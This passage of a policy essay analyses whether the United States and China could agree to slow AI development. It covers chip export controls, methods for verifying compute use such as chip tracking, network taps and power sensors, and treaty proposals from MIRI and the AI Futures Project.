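Restrictions like these make a request to slow down less believable, though perhaps not by as much as Chinese commentators suggest. As an example with invented numbers, suppose Beijing thinks Washington is equally likely to honour a mutual slowdown or to exploit one, and that an honest Washington would tighten chip controls 60% of the time, as insurance, while a dishonest one would do so 90% of the time. If Beijing sees the controls tighten, it should lower its estimate that Washington is honest from 50% to 40%. The drop is modest because an honest Washington would often tighten controls too, but it takes Beijing further from the two-thirds confidence it would need in the simple assurance game.

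The terms of a slowdown may matter more than the signal. If both countries stopped frontier training for a year while the United States kept tightening chip controls, China would restart with even less compute relative to the United States. The pause would halt competition in training, where China is close, while letting the United States extend its lead in compute, where China is far behind. China would have good reason to demand that the United States freeze the controls too. The United States would want something in return, since China could spend the same year building chip factories.

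Goodwill between the leaders may not protect such a bargain. Zhu Feng, of Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but doubted that it would change America's basic choice to compete, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, are also signalling that they will press for stricter controls on high-end chips, so a Chinese negotiator would have to consider whether an American promise to relax those controls could survive the new Congress.

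### What the chip controls have achieved

The controls have made computing power scarcer in China. GDN Online reports that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in early 2026 that a lack of advanced chipmaking machines was holding the industry back. He had little reason to exaggerate the success of an American policy, and he still said a Chinese company would very probably lead the world in AI within three to five years.

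It is less clear how much the controls have slowed Chinese models. Chi Zhang, a manager at Alibaba's cloud business, said in June that China lagged in computing power but was only "100 days behind" in frontier models (Shen, 2026, *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*). He sells AI services, so he may have reason to understate the gap, and his figure is less than half of most American estimates. But even a seven-month gap would be small given China's shortage of compute, which distillation and efficient engineering have probably partly offset. China might have been level or ahead by now without the controls, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

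Chinese commentators reply that more restrictions will only speed up China's efforts to supply itself (Asia Times, 2026). The market for Nvidia's H200, the best chip Chinese companies can buy under an American licence, offers some support for this. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind. If Chinese buyers do not want the chips already on offer, a promise to sell them more is a weaker reward for slowing down. But the Chinese government's objections to the rule on rented chips suggest that it still values foreign computing power, perhaps because data centres abroad have newer chips than the H200.

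The new rule will also make any Chinese slowdown in 2027 harder to interpret. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until about 17 February, to obtain a licence. Chinese laboratories might lose access to chips and release fewer models later that year for that reason alone.

### Whether controls can pay for a slowdown

Supporters of combining chip controls with pacing, Amodei among them, argue that a country can safely slow down only if it is ahead, so restricting a rival's access to chips gives the leading country more time for safety research. On this view, Beijing's annoyance at the controls matters little, because the United States would slow down only as far as its lead allowed and would not need China's agreement.

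The argument works for a short slowdown. By simple subtraction, a seven-month lead covers about half of the minimum extra year that Amodei wanted, and a 14-month lead would cover all of it but not much more. This may be too pessimistic, given ChinaTalk's argument about distillation. But anyone who thinks safety will take several years also needs China to slow down, and has to weigh the months that controls add to the lead against how much they reduce the chance of an agreement.

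The argument also assumes that someone will use the lead for safety. Amodei may intend to, but he does not control American policy, and the president, who does, has said that he wants to keep the lead. If American developers keep racing, the controls only put China further behind without slowing the race. Chinese critics expect this outcome, so it is hard for an American company to persuade them that this time the lead is for safety. An American developer could weaken their case by visibly giving up part of its lead before asking China for anything. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model is a small step of this kind, but Chinese observers cannot confirm it, and the chip rule took effect in the same month.

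## Technical studies of checking an AI slowdown

To confirm a delay like Anthropic's, or any larger slowdown, an inspector would have to answer four questions:

1. How many advanced AI chips does the country have?
2. Where are they?
3. What are they doing?
4. Does forbidden research continue anywhere else?

Most studies start with chips because frontier training requires large amounts of compute, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues, and because chips are easier to find than ideas. But inspectors who confirm that a million declared chips are serving customers learn little about another 50,000 in an undeclared building.

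### Counting and finding the chips

Inspectors would begin with each government's own declaration of its chips and data centres. They could compare it with sales records, since only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking the chips instead of searching for secret data centres. A hidden site may be hard to spot, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

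Smuggling can make sales records badly wrong. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Outsiders made these estimates, partly from indictments and press reports. They could count the chips more accurately if the Chinese government let them see its companies' records, though smugglers have little reason to keep accurate records.

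Inspectors could then visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately, if governments let the inspectors in. Checking the chips' locations remotely could replace some visits. A server sends a chip a challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. The method depends on keeping a key inside the chip secret, because anyone who extracted the key could reply from elsewhere.

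The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification features for AI chips to keep the chips out of countries like China. According to TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025), the plan left open how these features would work and what they would cost.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator records everything its chips do and then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. An H100 working at 40% of its top speed performs about 1.25 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a year. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, 10% of a year's chip time is enough for 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the limit on a training run were 10<sup>24</sup> operations, inspectors would have to account for more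 than 99% of that year's chip time.

**Training records.** Inspectors can test the register by rerunning some of the recorded work to see whether it gives the recorded result. If a fraction f of the entries are false and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>.

If 1% of log entries are false, inspectors who rerun 300 chosen at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. If 0.1% are false, they need to rerun about 3,000 for the same chance. Rerunning therefore takes only a small share of the original compute, but it tests only what the operator recorded. It also requires machines that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart consider hard to achieve.

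A network tap copies the data that passes between chips, or in and out of the building, creating a record that the operator did not write. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes that the operator keep the copied data while the inspector receives only hashes, which are short codes computed from the data. A hash does not reveal the data, but it would no longer match if anyone altered the data. The inspector later picks hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data inside a sealed room at the data centre. Three computers examine the data there, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and a result leaves the room only if all three agree.

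The draft's target is a system that adds less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, to the price of the hardware it monitors. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps inside a data centre would cost about 0.2% to 1.5% of the total, though they could probably capture only a sample of the traffic.

Inspectors could hinder AI training by limiting how fast data leaves a group of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, whereas a model answering questions sends out only text. At a limit of 10 megabytes a second, one full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take 28 hours to send, while text for customers would pass easily. Scher and Thiergart find this approach especially promising because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to the operator's code. Training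 methods that exchange less data would make it less effective.

Training an AI model draws electricity in a different pattern from running it for customers, and a sensor outside the chip can record these patterns. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that inspectors could tell the two uses apart if a government tried to disguise one as the other. Researchers have since tested this.

**Devices attached to chips.** A secure processor beside each chip could save snapshots of its memory or control which other chips it connects to. One design would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with the device. Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Building such functions into the chips themselves would give inspectors the clearest view, but China and the United States would each have to trust the other's chip designers.

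### Asking the people involved

Research on algorithms may need few chips, so monitoring chips is a poor way to detect it. Inspectors would have to rely more on employees and spies. They could interview researchers, as the evaluators inside Anthropic already can, and governments could protect and reward employees who report violations.

The more people work on a covert AI project, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. If each person had a 1% chance a year of doing so, independently of the others, a project with 20 people would have an 18% chance of exposure in a year, and one with 500 people a 99% chance. A government that chose its staff for loyalty and watched their families could reduce both figures substantially. Intelligence agencies do not need the rival's permission to look, but they may be unable to show other governments their evidence without exposing its source.

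### How ready the methods are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the second large survey, draws on 18 expert interviews. It describes six layers of checks: features built into chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence. Each layer, if fully developed, could detect violations by itself, so the others could still detect them if one failed.

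The two surveys largely agree on what governments could use now. Scher and Thiergart say that an agreement is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon, because inspectors with wide physical access can often substitute for missing technology. But they also say that the vast majority of their methods need years of research. Baker and colleagues find that the three methods based on people are closest to ready, though their effectiveness is uncertain. They expect that governments could get around the technical methods until research has progressed substantially.

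The best test so far is Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), which used a sensor clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 to record 23.4 hours of its current. Kimpson taught a program what the permitted work looked like and had it flag everything else. This matters because inspectors can't anticipate every way to disguise training. In two other 2026 tests that Kimpson summarizes, programs taught to recognize training were 97% and 98% accurate, but the share of training they caught fell to 43% and 48% against some new disguises. An additional check raised one of these shares to at least 98%.

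Kimpson's program flagged at least 99.9% of five-second samples of training, including training disguised in five ways. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 hidden episodes in its main trial, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate closely, but at that rate a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before investigating. The model in the test had 168 million parameters, about one six-thousandth the size of a trillion-parameter model, and nobody adapted the disguises to the detector. Kimpson also found that the monitor can miss training without warning if the operator interferes with the original recording of permitted work, so inspectors would have to control that stage closely.

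Other parts of the technology exist mainly as designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a schematic design for a device that records a data centre's traffic in a way both sides could trust. According to the system overview, such a design still needs engineering work and attempts to break it. The paper's author has reproduced a small model's calculations exactly. Inspectors would need this kind of exact reproduction to compare a rerun with the original. Amodo Design, which hosted Kimpson's chip, is studying whether taps can split very fast optical signals under realistic conditions.

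| Method | State at the end of 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and sales records | Usable now | Smuggled chips |
| Visits and cameras | Usable now | Governments have to admit inspectors |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable now | Loyal or frightened staff |
| Intelligence | In use | Evidence is hard to share |
| Chips that report their location | Needs more secure chips | Stolen keys |
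| Power sensors | Tested on individual chips | False alarms, and interference with the reference recording |
| Rerunning recorded work | Exact match shown for a small model | Needs machines both sides trust |
| Network taps | Components exist, whole system on paper | Very high data speeds |
| Limits on connections | On paper, using existing equipment | Training that exchanges less data |
| Secure devices beside chips | On paper | Tampering, and distrust of the maker |

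Nobody appears to have reported a trial in which one government's inspectors monitored another's AI data centre.

### A halt led by the United States and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out how these methods could support a complete treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. Their proposed agreement would therefore last until somebody could build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades.

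The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join. It would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the compute this low ceiling allows, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, about five times. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuing access to them there until tamper-resistant devices could take over part of the inspectors' work.

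The agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to check. The plan would start with smaller steps and build up to the full treaty. Its costs would include lost benefits from better AI, leaked secrets, losses for industry and investors, and the end of the American lead. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the will to sign the treaty.

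### How many hidden chips would be enough

The number of undeclared chips needed to finish a training run is

chips = operations in the run ÷ (top speed × share of top speed achieved × seconds available).

Assume H100s at 989 trillion operations a second, 40% of top speed and one year to finish. At MIRI's price of roughly $31,000 a chip:

| Training run | Operations | H100s for one year | Cost of the chips |
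|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's threshold for approval | 10<sup>22</sup> | 1 | $31,000 |
| MIRI's ceiling | 10<sup>24</sup> | 80 | $2.5 million |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 290 | $9 million |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5,300 | $165 million |
| Ten times GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 53,000 | $1.7 billion |

MIRI would leave groups of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. Sixteen H100s could pass the training-compute threshold for approval in under three weeks, but would need five years to reach the ceiling on training compute. The limit therefore seems sensible if each small group of chips works alone, but much weaker if groups can work together.

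The table counts only the final run. A developer also uses compute on experiments and failed attempts, and if these took three times as much as the final run, secretly training a model like GPT-5 would take about 21,000 chips. Chips scattered over several sites would probably also work less efficiently. The 5,300 H100s for the final run alone would draw about 7 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. That load would be easier to hide among ordinary industrial sites than a modern frontier data centre's.

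### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, would let development continue at a pace the United States and China set together. The Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed some of the plan's text, summarizes its system of checks. In the late 2020s the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres called "whitesites". Each country could send auditors to the other's whitesites. The post estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.

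From the early 2030s, both countries would raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems for safety research until about 2040.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. It assumes that China would hide the other 1.5% and use them to build the most dangerous military AI it could. It calculates that a covert project of that size would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

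Epoch AI's median estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. 1.5% of that stock would be 30,000 chips, enough to repeat GPT-5's training run in about two months. A covert project could therefore easily reproduce a model from 2025, and 1.5% would probably be many more chips by the date of the agreement. The estimate of more than a decade is for overtaking the rest of the world with a small fraction of its compute, which is much harder.

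The 98.5% figure is also a forecast of what two cooperating governments could achieve. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled chips differ by 1.3 million, more than 40 times the 30,000 chips that would stay hidden, so auditors would need much better records than outsiders have today.

### Better algorithms

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year, the number of chips needed for a model like GPT-5 would fall from 5,300 to 590 after two years. After a little more than five years it would reach 16, MIRI's limit for an unmonitored group. An agreement meant to last decades would fail long before its term was up unless it also slowed research.

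MIRI proposes banning research to slow progress in algorithms, but inspectors would have to enforce the ban mostly through interviews and whistleblowers, and nobody knows how effective these would be. Plan A is also meant to slow this progress, but it would make AI research public so that no company or government could hide a dangerous discovery. However, a covert project could read everything the open projects published.

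A critic replying to the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to restrict publication instead, and to let American and Chinese officials watch each other's laboratories. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's creators, replied that limiting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that mutual supervision would give both governments any very efficient algorithm, which either could then use in secret. Others expect most progress in algorithms to depend on large amounts of compute, in which case limits on chips would slow that progress too. Both proposals depend heavily on how fast algorithms can improve with little compute, so that may be the most useful thing for researchers to measure.

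### Secrets

Engineers hope to ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security by showing inspectors only the result of a check. Nuclear arms control has a precedent called CIVET, a system that reads sensitive measurements of a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed. The sealed room in the system overview works on the same principle.

A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could let an operator prove that it ran an approved model without revealing the weights. These proofs are still slow to produce. In one demonstration, a single chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (roughly pieces of words). Checking only a random sample would reduce the computation needed.

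Limiting how fast data can leave the sealed room protects a model much better than a training method. At one kilobit a second, stealing a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, but stealing a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds. A leader whose advantage lies in its methods therefore has good reason to worry about even a small leak.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to calling Plan A's system trustless, because each government would still have to trust the first declaration of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the other side's promise not to use inspections for spying. He is right that "trustless" is the wrong word, but with several independent checks, no single one of these would have to be perfect. If six checks each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, and one trick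 could not defeat several of them at once, together they would expose it 88% of the time, well above the 32% that deters a breakout in Gan's main example.

### Preparation and alarms

In Gan's main example, a pause can last 18.9 months, so equipment that takes one to two years to prepare would not be ready for most of it. MIRI's plan deals with this by starting with inspectors and adding devices later, but the early inspections would be the most intrusive, and governments are most likely to refuse those.

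Governments could develop verification equipment before they want an agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds that early research could lower both the cost of verification and the security concerns it raises. Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether a slowdown would do more good than harm, but their *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* still calls for the United States to speed up work on verification. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the engineers doing this work as a small group. Chinese and Western researchers now write some of the policy research together, including *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026).

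Even with better sensors, governments would still have to decide how to respond to an alarm. The system overview warns that a failed check might come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. The agreement will soon collapse if governments treat every fault as a violation, but excusing every alarm as a fault would make cheating safe. The overview recommends that both sides agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive checks that ends with a finding of either error or intent. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* similarly argues that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see each other's compute but has no procedure for deciding what to do next.
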